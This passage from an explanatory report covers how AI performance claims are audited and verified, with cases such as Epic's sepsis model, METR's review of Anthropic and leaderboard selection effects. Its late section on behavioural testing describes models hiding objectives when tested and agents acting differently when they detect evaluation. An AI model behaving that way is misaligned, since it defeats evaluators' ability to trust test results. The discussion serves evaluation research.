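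Some of these engagements examine how people designed, built and used a system as well as what it produces. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls this assurance, to distinguish it from an audit, which mainly checks what the finished system produces. The paper's method starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage. The assessor interviews those people using a prepared list of questions, rates the system against a table of good practices, and writes a report with recommendations.

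The audit part matters most for an advertised percentage, since a careful process can still produce a bad agent. But interviews can uncover problems that don't show up in a score. An assessor who asked the refund vendor's engineers how they had improved the agent might learn that they had tuned it on the 500 test requests.

The researchers tried their method on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and also interviewed six experts. They found that it worked in both settings and identified problems specific to each system. This is early evidence, since the researchers ran the trials themselves. They also did not try to show that a good process leads to better results.

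Sometimes a customer checks the claim. The best-known case involves Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. Hundreds of hospitals used its program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the program on the records of the University of Michigan's hospital.

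The researchers compared the scores from Epic's sepsis program with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays over about ten months, without choosing cases by hand. Of those stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

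At the alert level the testers examined, the program raised an alarm in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so 88% of the alarms were false. The program missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It was right in about 80% of stays, while a program that never raised an alarm would have been right in 93%.

Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the program before using it. Tuning the alert level would change the number of alarms but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one level. A stronger objection is that one hospital may not be typical.

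The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the program and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current version. A later Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), suggested why a program like this can look better than it is. Across whole hospital stays, the original program ranked patients correctly 87% of the time, but only 62% of the time for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection, it did about as well as chance. The program seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which makes its warnings less useful to them.

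### A review with access to internal data

Outsiders can't test some claims, such as claims about how fast a company's unreleased models are improving, so a reviewer has to work mainly from the company's own records. METR did this at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

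According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's estimate from benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

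Internal access changed the result in at least two ways, one of which was by adding the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that a single strong release had caused a one-time jump.

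METR could also compare a public statement with the private one behind it. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher true figure "plausible". One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

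This is the most useful thing internal access can provide to anyone checking advertisements. The public claim may have been literally true, and no outside test of the product could have shown how close the company thought the claim was to being false. A reviewer inside the refund vendor might similarly find a memo that lists the agent's accuracy on live requests as 92%.

The public can't see all the evidence METR saw. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could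 and couldn't discuss. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached any conclusion.

A reader can therefore see what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence it used, but can't repeat the central reasoning. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, conceded that the redactions make the work hard to verify, and declined to provide the full report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development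 at Anthropic*). A confidential copy would let a second group check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details, which seems a sensible compromise.

METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgment in the meantime. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

Reviews with internal access also vary widely in depth. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for a pre-release check and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit the text, although METR approved the final version. An ad that mentions "an independent evaluation by METR" could refer to a limited review like this one or to a deeper one.

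### What an outside tester of the refund agent would need

The quickest outside check would be to regrade the vendor's existing results. Suppose two independent graders re-examine 100 of the 480 decisions that the vendor marked correct and find that 5 were wrong. The best estimate is then that 24 of the 480 were wrong, so the agent got 456 of 500 right, or 91.2%. Because the sample is small, the number of wrong decisions among the 480 could be anywhere from about 10 to 54. This check would reveal generous grading, but it couldn't correct for the vendor's choice of easy requests.

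To check the claim about "refund requests" in general, the tester would need considerably more:

- Access to all requests from a range of stores, so that the tester can draw the sample.
- The version of the agent on sale, connected to a copy of a store's systems so that no real money moves.
- Each store's refund policy, and the payment records that show where money went.
- The vendor's records of earlier tests, dropped requests and customer complaints.
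- The right to publish failures, and to disclose what the vendor refused to provide.

The tester should also buy the agent through an ordinary account, under another name, and run some of the same requests on it. If the purchased agent does clearly worse than the one the vendor supplied, advertising the supplied agent's results would be like advertising o3's prerelease score, because customers would get a weaker product than the one tested.

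Suppose the tester draws 1,070 requests from 12 clothing stores, in proportion to each store's volume, and the agent resolves 985 correctly. That is 92.1%, with an interval of about 90.3% to 93.5%.

| Claim | Could the report confirm it? |
|---|---|
| "Resolved 92% of a random sample of requests from 12 clothing stores" | Yes |
| "Resolves at least 90% of requests" at these stores | Yes, for this version and period |
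| "Resolves 96% of requests" | No, the result contradicts it |
| "Resolves at least 90% of requests" at any clothing store | Only if results were similar across the 12 stores |
| "Better than your staff" | Only if the tester graded staff decisions on comparable requests |
| "Never pays the wrong person" | No, even if the tester saw no such payment |

For the last claim, 1,070 requests without a misdirected payment would show only that the rate is probably below 0.28%, by the rule of three.

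## Independence, access and cost in third-party testing

An outside test protects buyers only if the tester is free to reach an unwelcome result and publish it. Under an ordinary commercial contract, the vendor picks the laboratory, pays it, and decides what it may see and whether to release the report. Each of these powers can bias the published figure, even if everyone is honest.

### How a vendor can influence the result

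Suppose the refund vendor asks two laboratories how they would grade its agent on 2,000 requests, 100 of which are ambiguous under the store's policy. Laboratory A would count the ambiguous requests as failures, and Laboratory B would count them as successes. If the agent gets 1,800 of the 1,900 clear requests right, it scores 90% at A and 95% at B. Both methods are defensible, but the vendor will hire B, and laboratories that want work will learn to grade as B does. To prevent this, someone other than the vendor can choose the tester at random from the qualified laboratories.

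A tester paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be rehired. Vendors could instead pay into a common pool that pays each tester a fee set in advance. A fixed fee gives testers a reason to do as little work as possible, so a second tester would also need to repeat a random share of the tests. If each test has a 20% chance of being repeated, a careless laboratory that runs ten tests a year has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be repeated.

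A vendor can also hide bad results. An agent with a true accuracy of 90% would pass the 1,070-request test described earlier at most 5% of the time. But if the vendor hires five laboratories, the chance that at least one test passes rises to as much as 23%, and the vendor can publish only a passing report. Advance registration requires the tester to file the claim, product version, sample size and pass mark in a public register before starting, so anyone can see that five tests began but the vendor published only one report. If the testers also have a right to publish, they can release the other four.

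Limits on access are harder to deal with. If the vendor withholds payment records, the tester may have to rely on the agent's own report that a refund went through. Buyers can't always supply the records, because the vendor may hold those too. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company for data about its own system and failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely records. They propose that testers list the evidence they need before they start, that a neutral body settle disputes over access, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid finding. Vendors could then no longer turn a likely failure into a pass by withholding records. Disclosing gaps also helps. METR had to leave most of its best evidence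 out of its public report on Anthropic, but it could tell readers that it had done so.

A vendor can learn the test items because its servers receive every request the tester sends. The tester therefore has to keep the items hidden until the test begins and replace them after each use.

Nobody appears to have tried these remedies together on AI products. The best evidence about them comes from factories and household appliances.

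### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times to measure its pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

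Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's cooperation. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, and they randomly placed about half of these in a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
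- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Factories in the ordinary system reported paying about $480.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced repeat measurements, called backchecks, of a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks, from $700 per audit for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

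Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories in the ordinary system without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the factories in both groups.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
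| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is where an auditor would put an invented number to avoid attention. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once also reported higher pollution under the reformed rules, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

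Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. An honest report put these factories at the greatest risk, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the factories.

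The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best together. Without backchecks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Backchecks alone would do little if factories could keep choosing lenient auditors. The researchers also raised the money for the pool, so the study doesn't show how well the pool would work if factories had to fund it. False reporting also continued at a lower level, as the 39% in the table suggests.

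Before the experiment, auditors were already certified, rotated and at risk of being struck off, yet they still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. This suggests that accreditation alone may not keep AI testers honest. Low prices were another warning sign. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors who charged $480 could not have been taking all the measurements. Grading 2,000 refund decisions properly costs about $13,300 in labor, so a laboratory that offers to do it for $3,000 deserves the same suspicion.

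The Gujarat result may transfer less well to AI testing in other respects. A pollution reading has a true value that a second visit can roughly recover, but two careful graders can disagree about whether an AI product handled a refund correctly. If testers were paid for matching the second grader, they might learn to guess that grader's opinion. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and went to a regulator with real power, whereas a vendor that gets a strict tester in a voluntary scheme can leave.

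### Energy Star before and after outside certification

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for products that use less energy than comparable models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested how easily a dishonest company could get it. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 imaginary products. The program approved 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

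One approved product was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials said probably nobody had read its description, because an automated system handled the application and the energy figures looked plausible. A computer monitor received approval within 30 minutes. The company's website picture of an air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it.

The scheme relied on the manufacturer's own figures for most products and required outside verification for only four of the 20. This requirement stopped a ventilating fan, because officials asked the testing body named in the application and learned that it had never tested the fan. It also stopped a light bulb that lacked certification from an accredited laboratory. The air cleaner had to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials accepted an email from the fake company saying that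 it did. Officials never answered the application for the fourth product, a string of lights. The outside test requirement therefore helped only when someone contacted the tester. A store owner who sees "independently tested" on a vendor's website can do the same.

GAO gave its imaginary products figures that met the standard, so the investigation shows that false claims could be accepted, but not how many real products wrongly carried the label. GAO also didn't examine the checks made after products went on sale.

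The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs ENERGY STAR, began requiring outside certification for new products on 1 January 2011, according to EPA slides. Under the present rules, described in ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification*, an EPA-recognized laboratory must test every product and a recognized certification body must review the results before the product can carry the label. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products* also sets a minimum share of models to be retested each year after products go on sale, from 5% to 20% depending on product type. EPA can nominate up to half of these models, and the certification body picks the rest at random, according to ENERGY STAR. The manufacturer pays and may dispute a failure, and EPA publishes a list of disqualified products.

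EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that 94% of the 1,218 models retested in 2023 complied, and that the agency disqualified 74 models that year. The compliance rate is encouraging, but there is no earlier rate for real products to compare it with. EPA also nominates some of the models, so the 94% is not an estimate for everything on sale. Results varied widely by product type. Lighting accounted for about 11% of the tests but 61% of the disqualifications, although some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year. Certification bodies tested 77 computers that year, and EPA disqualified one.

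The reformed scheme still has a conflict of interest. Manufacturers pay the certification bodies, and each body retests products it certified itself, so a failure may reflect badly on its own work. Selecting products at random reduces this problem, and so does buying the test units in ordinary shops, because the manufacturer can't supply a specially prepared one. Electronic Design's *Passing the stress test for energy efficiency* (2011) describes such purchases.

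### A finding about a use, not a brand

Several American states have begun to recognize independent verification organizations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Kalkar and colleagues describe a design for such bodies that resembles Gujarat's reformed system. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pool, and an administrator would choose the tester. A company could object to a tester who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. Testers would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, and could not sell advice to the companies they test. A separate body would review a sample of their work.

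Their most useful proposal for advertising is to limit each finding to a defined use of a particular version, never extending it to a developer, a family of models or a brand. A verified claim for the refund agent would name the version, the kind of store, the languages, the permitted actions and anything the tester left out. "RefundBot is independently verified" would not qualify. If the vendor replaced the model inside the agent, someone would have to review the finding.

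The same version of the refund agent drops from 92.2% to 88.4% at the store with many non-English requests, so a badge on the brand would mislead that store from the start.

No two stores are identical and few can afford their own test, but findings this narrow can still be useful. Kalkar and colleagues say only that a finding should not transfer *automatically*. A store owner can reweight the published results for their own mix of requests, and the vendor can argue from evidence that the finding carries over. It remains unclear how large a software update has to be before the old finding no longer applies.

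The design is untested, and most of the bodies it depends on don't exist yet. The four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so the compulsory fees would fund their own field. Evidence from Gujarat gives good support to their argument that the customer shouldn't choose the examiner, but there is much less evidence that anyone could run the whole structure at a reasonable price.

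They also list the relevant American laws as of October 2026. Five had passed:

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets verification bodies earn a state designation for expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use them. |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved bodies. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. |
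| Illinois SB 315 | Requires the largest AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. |
| Virginia HB 797 | Commissions a study of whether such bodies would be useful. |

None of these would require the refund vendor to have its 96% figure checked. Two federal proposals, a discussion draft and a bill introduced in July, also focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Connecticut's pilot comes closest to the vendor's situation because it covers finished systems and gives companies an incentive to volunteer. But that incentive also makes a lenient verifier more attractive, so much depends on how strictly the state supervises the verifiers it approves.

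### Checks before sale, voluntary checks or penalties afterwards

The case for compulsory checks before sale is strongest when a product's mistakes do permanent harm to people who did not choose it. A fine does not help a patient whose sepsis a hospital's software missed. Self-certification did little to keep invented products out of Energy Star, and buyers of AI software are often no better able to judge a vendor's figures than Energy Star's officials were. American drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their trials since 1992, which is a precedent for making sellers pay for the checks.

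The cost falls hardest on small companies, because the number of test cases depends on the claim, not the company's size. Suppose a full outside test of a refund agent costs $60,000. That is 6% of annual revenue for a vendor that earns $1 million a year and 0.06% for one that earns $100 million. If the small vendor releases a new version every two months and each version needs a new test, it spends 36% of its revenue on testing. Fees that rise with a company's size, which Kalkar and colleagues suggest, would spread the cost more fairly but wouldn't reduce the total.

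How long third-party testing delays a sale depends on the product. When Energy Star introduced outside certification, Electronic Design reported that a computer might take five to ten business days if it already had a safety certificate, while an LED lamp could take about two years because the laboratory had to run it for thousands of hours. EPA reduced the delay for lamps by allowing provisional approval after 3,000 hours. Leading AI laboratories release a new model about every two months, so a check that took a month would use up half the time before the next release. A milder rule could let vendors sell a new version immediately but forbid them to advertise an accuracy figure until the check was finished.

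A compulsory system also needs officials who can write a good test for every kind of product in advance. The many faults in coding benchmarks show how difficult that is even for specialists. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. If a government made today's methods compulsory, companies might spend years passing flawed tests.

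Supporters of voluntary verification can reasonably argue that it lets methods improve before anyone has to use them. A good vendor can pay for verification to stand out, large buyers can ask for it in their contracts, and a small company with a low-cost, low-risk product can skip it. But the vendors that most need checking will opt out. If buyers don't know which verifiers are strict, a lenient one may also attract most of the business.

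Energy Star combines the two approaches by making its label voluntary but requiring manufacturers to pass an outside test before using it. The same rule would suit AI claims quite well. A vendor could publish its own results if it identified them as its own, but would need an assigned tester and a registered plan before using the phrase "independently verified".

The third approach, which the FTC currently follows, is to let companies advertise first, then punish those that lack evidence. Honest companies avoid both the delay and the tester's fee, though they still have to do their own testing. A regulator needs good evidence only about the claim it is challenging, as in the Workado case, rather than a test for every product. It can also pursue the claims that do the most damage.

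Rivals can do some of this work. They understand the product, and they lose sales when a competitor makes false claims. The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets American companies sue competitors over deceptive claims. Energy Star officials told GAO that some manufacturers tested each other's products. Complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement between LG and the Department of Energy on how to test certain refrigerators. The department later ordered LG to remove the label from some models, and by 2010 the two were in court over the test method. Rivals can therefore find a problem without settling it, and they have little reason to complain if they exaggerate in the same way. Access can also limit them. Anyone can buy a refrigerator, but a rival vendor would need a store's real requests to test the refund agent fairly.

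American food labeling shows the risk of relying on enforcement alone. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, recount that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found misstated amounts of vitamins A and C on 48% of the products it sampled. Both federal food-labeling agencies later gave up random checks, and the FDA won only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. The FDA has other enforcement tools, so the injunction count understates its activity, but hundreds of thousands of claims were on the market.

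Penalties deter a company only if the expected cost exceeds the gain:

smallest deterrent penalty = profit from the false claim / chance of being caught.

If a vendor earns $500,000 from an inflated accuracy figure and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be at least $10 million to offset the expected gain. Workado and IntelliVision paid nothing under their first orders, although bad publicity and the threat of later fines also provide some deterrence.

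The choice between checking a product before use and relying on enforcement afterwards should therefore depend mainly on whether anyone can repair the harm. A store can repay a customer whose refund its AI agent wrongly refused, so enforcement afterwards, along with a strictly controlled voluntary label, is probably enough for such agents. For software that helps decide who gets medical treatment, a check before use seems worth the delay. In both cases, a regulator could retest a random sample of products after sale, as Energy Star does. This costs far less than testing everything in advance and makes a false claim riskier for every vendor.

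### What tests of behavior can't establish

Even a well-paid, randomly assigned tester with full access to the product's behavior can't confirm every kind of claim. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no test of a model's outputs can show that it has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested gives the same answers as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

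Seth and Sankarapu's argument is about properties inside the model, but most performance claims are about its behavior. They accept that behavioral tests are enough to show that a capability exists, or that bias or robustness stays within stated bounds. Such tests can also support a claimed success rate on a defined set of cases, because that claim is about behavior too.

| Claim about the refund agent | Can a test of its behavior support it? |
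|---|---|
| "Resolved 92% of a random sample of requests" | Yes |
| "Can process a refund request in Spanish" | Yes, by doing it |
| "Error rates for men and women differ by less than two points" | Yes, if the sample is large enough |
| "Has no hidden objectives" | No |
| "Has no tendency to deceive customers" | No |

For claims of the last two kinds, Seth and Sankarapu want testers to examine the model's internal activity as well. They cite a study in which simple detectors trained on that activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, false alarms could outnumber real ones if deception is rare. For example, if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a detector that caught 97% of deceptive answers would flag about 97 of them and 999 honest ones in every 100,000 answers. Outside testers also rarely get the access they would need, and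 Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

The problem can also affect ordinary performance claims if a product behaves differently when someone is measuring it. This has been a concern with appliances for years, and GAO noted findings that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. A refund agent that recognized test requests might handle them more carefully, and its 92% would then apply only to its behavior under test. Unlike with hidden objectives, the tester can practically address this by grading a random sample of decisions the agent has already made for real customers, when it had no sign that anyone would check.

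## Wording the claim and keeping it accurate after release

Suppose the refund vendor has tested its agent properly. It drew 1,070 requests at random from 12 US clothing stores, and version 3.2 of the agent, RefundBot, resolved 987 of them correctly, or 92%. Because only 160 of the requests were in languages other than English, the vendor drew another 280 non-English requests. The agent correctly resolved 352 of these 440, or 80%. The marketing department now has to write a claim based on these results, and that claim can mislead buyers even if every number in it is correct.

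### How a sound result becomes a misleading sentence

The easiest mistake is to quote the best part of a result. Each of the 12 stores supplied about 89 requests. Even if the agent were equally accurate at all of them, the best store would score about 96% by chance. The vendor could then advertise "resolves up to 96% of refund requests", which is true of one store. A salesperson may later shorten "up to 96%" to "typically 96%", repeating the figure the vendor started with. The average is much more informative for a buyer, especially if the vendor also gives the range across stores.

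The vendor could also omit the cost of achieving the score. For example, majority voting over three decisions could raise the score to about 98% but would roughly triple the cost of running the model. If most customers buy the cheaper single-decision mode, the 98% doesn't apply to their product, much as OpenAI's 25% for o3 didn't apply to the version on sale. An ad that quotes the 98% should name the mode and its price.

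Finally, the 80% resolution rate for non-English requests belongs next to the 92%, not in a footnote. The agent resolved 94.4% of the English requests in the random sample (859 of 910), so a store that gets half its requests in Spanish should expect about 87%, not 92%. That store's owner most needs the 80% figure but is no more likely than anyone else to read a footnote.

### Choosing the best of 27 versions

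Companies can also select the best result before they publish anything. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by d points should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, excluding ties.

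*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few developers had tested several unreleased versions at once and were free to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the leaderboard for models that handle images. The paper found no such tests by academic laboratories.

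They then tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, because choosing the highest score favors versions that got lucky in testing. If N versions are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best score exceeds the average by about 1.5σ for 10 versions and 2σ for 27. It is hard to say how many points that is, because σ is hard to determine and the study's simulation results are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

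LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning about 51.6% of votes. LMArena also said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, that any developer may test several versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

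LMArena is right that the luck fades if people keep voting on the same version, and that choosing a version that really is better doesn't harm buyers if they can get it. But a company usually advertises its score at launch, before many new votes have arrived. The overlapping margins also support part of the researchers' case, because they mean a model can move several places by luck. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one customers can use. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

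The researchers wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently. LMArena did not agree, but it said that if more than 10 models had been in testing at the same time, it would label a score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Similarly, if the refund vendor tries eight versions of RefundBot, it should pick the best one, test it again on a new random sample and advertise only the second result.

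### Comparing with rivals' published scores

Developers often compare their models with scores they didn't measure. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, November 2026) examined a random sample of 40 from 64 eligible technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run.

| Practice | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Re-ran the comparison models in one test setup | 8 |
| Copied some or all comparison scores from other reports | 22 |
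| Included any evaluation by a third party | 8 |

These developers could have re-run many of their competitors' models, since open-weight models are free to download. "Mistral 7B" re-ran every comparison model on its own tests. Companies that compare themselves with closed models probably copy scores at least as often, though the study did not cover them.

AI models did the coding for this study. A program checked that each quotation they gave was in the report, but no person had yet checked their interpretations. The two main coders agreed well on the items in the table (kappa between 0.73 and 0.88). The sample also left out the least documented models, those without a linked paper, so the results across all models may be worse.

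Copying a rival's score can be justified, since the rival may have withdrawn the model or made it too expensive to test. Türkoğlu asks developers to say which scores they copied, so readers know that a gap could come from differences in the tests rather than the models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations. In one check, it set aside 38 benchmarks because the reported scores came from conflicting test procedures.

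Their collection also shows how much choice developers have over which scores to report. A complete table of its models' scores on all 148 benchmarks would have 52,392 entries, but developers had reported only 10.3% of them. Most of the missing scores probably have an innocent explanation, since many benchmarks are newer than the models or irrelevant to them. But a reader can't tell which scores, if any, were left out because they were bad.

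A copied score can mislead in either direction. Suppose a rival of the refund vendor passes 10% of requests to employees and advertises a 95% resolution rate that counts only the requests its agent attempts. By RefundBot's definition, the rival resolves 85.5% of requests (0.90 × 95%). If the rival advertised its 95% next to RefundBot's 92%, it would look better despite resolving a smaller share of requests.

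To make a fair comparison, the vendor can run both agents on the same 1,070 requests and have the same people grade the results blind. Only the requests on which the agents differ then matter. If b is the number that only RefundBot got right and c the number that only the rival got right, then

difference = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n.

With b = 70 and c = 40, RefundBot leads by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.7 points. The vendor could say that RefundBot resolved more requests than the named version of the rival's agent in this test. It could not say "far more" with a lead this small, or "more than any other agent" after testing only one rival.

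### A claim that matches the evidence

The vendor's result supports the following claim:

> In our own test, RefundBot 3.2 correctly resolved 92% of refund requests without help from an employee (987 of 1,070). We drew the requests at random from those that customers sent to 12 US clothing stores between January and December 2026. For requests in languages other than English, the rate was 80%.

Each phrase prevents a particular misunderstanding.

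| Phrase | What a buyer might otherwise assume |
|---|---|
| "In our own test" | An independent laboratory measured the figure |
| "RefundBot 3.2" | The figure applies to whatever version is on sale |
| "correctly resolved" | The agent only had to close the request |
| "without help from an employee" | Requests that staff finished also count as successes |
| "987 of 1,070" | The figure is exact, or comes from a few dozen cases |
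| "at random" | The requests resemble those in the vendor's curated set |
| "12 US clothing stores" | The agent does equally well with electronics or in other countries |
| "between January and December 2026" | The result is recent, however old the ad is |
| "80%" for other languages | All customers get the same service |

The claim is in the past tense because it describes a result the vendor has already observed. It leaves out the margin of error, about 90% to 94%, which few store owners would want.

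### A shorter version for advertising

Marketers will object that hardly anyone reads a 52-word claim in an ad, and they are probably right. A precise sentence that buyers skip doesn't inform them. The vendor can answer this with a short claim that links to a full test statement, but the short claim still has to be accurate by itself. Here are some candidates:

| Short claim | Does the evidence support it? |
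|---|---|
| "Resolves 92% of refund requests correctly" | No. It covers every store and every later version. |
| "Resolves up to 97% of refund requests" | No. Only simple requests reached 97%. |
| "Resolved 92% of refund requests in our test at 12 US clothing stores" | Literally, but a store with many Spanish-speaking customers would expect too much. |
| "Resolved over 90% of English refund requests in our test at 12 US clothing stores" | Yes. The figure was 94.4%. |
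| "RefundBot 3.2 correctly resolved 92% of refund requests in our test at 12 US clothing stores, and 80% of non-English ones. See how we tested it." | Yes. |

The last version is half as long as the full claim. It omits the sample size, the random selection and the dates. It also omits "without help from an employee", but "resolved" already implies that, and the vendor counted a request as a failure if it went to an employee.

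A detail can move to the linked page if a buyer who never clicks would still form a correct belief. The sample size can move because a buyer who assumes the vendor checked a reasonable number of requests is right. The random selection can move for the same reason, but if staff had picked the requests by hand, the ad would have to say so. The 80% has to stay in the ad because a buyer who never saw it would not form a correct belief.

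The linked page should give the full claim, the margin of error, the results for each type of request and the range across stores. It should also explain how the graders worked and list anything the vendor left out.

This approach may lose the vendor some sales. A store owner who compares "92% in our test at 12 stores" with a rival's plain "98%" may well choose the rival, even if the rival has no evidence. The vendor can't fix that by itself, but large buyers often ask for test results before they sign, and the vendor will have them ready.

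The vendor should also test the wording. It could show the ad to 100 store owners and ask how many refund requests out of 100 they would expect the agent to resolve at their own store. If owners with many non-English customers still answer 92, the wording hasn't made the claim's limits clear.

### What the EU AI Act will require

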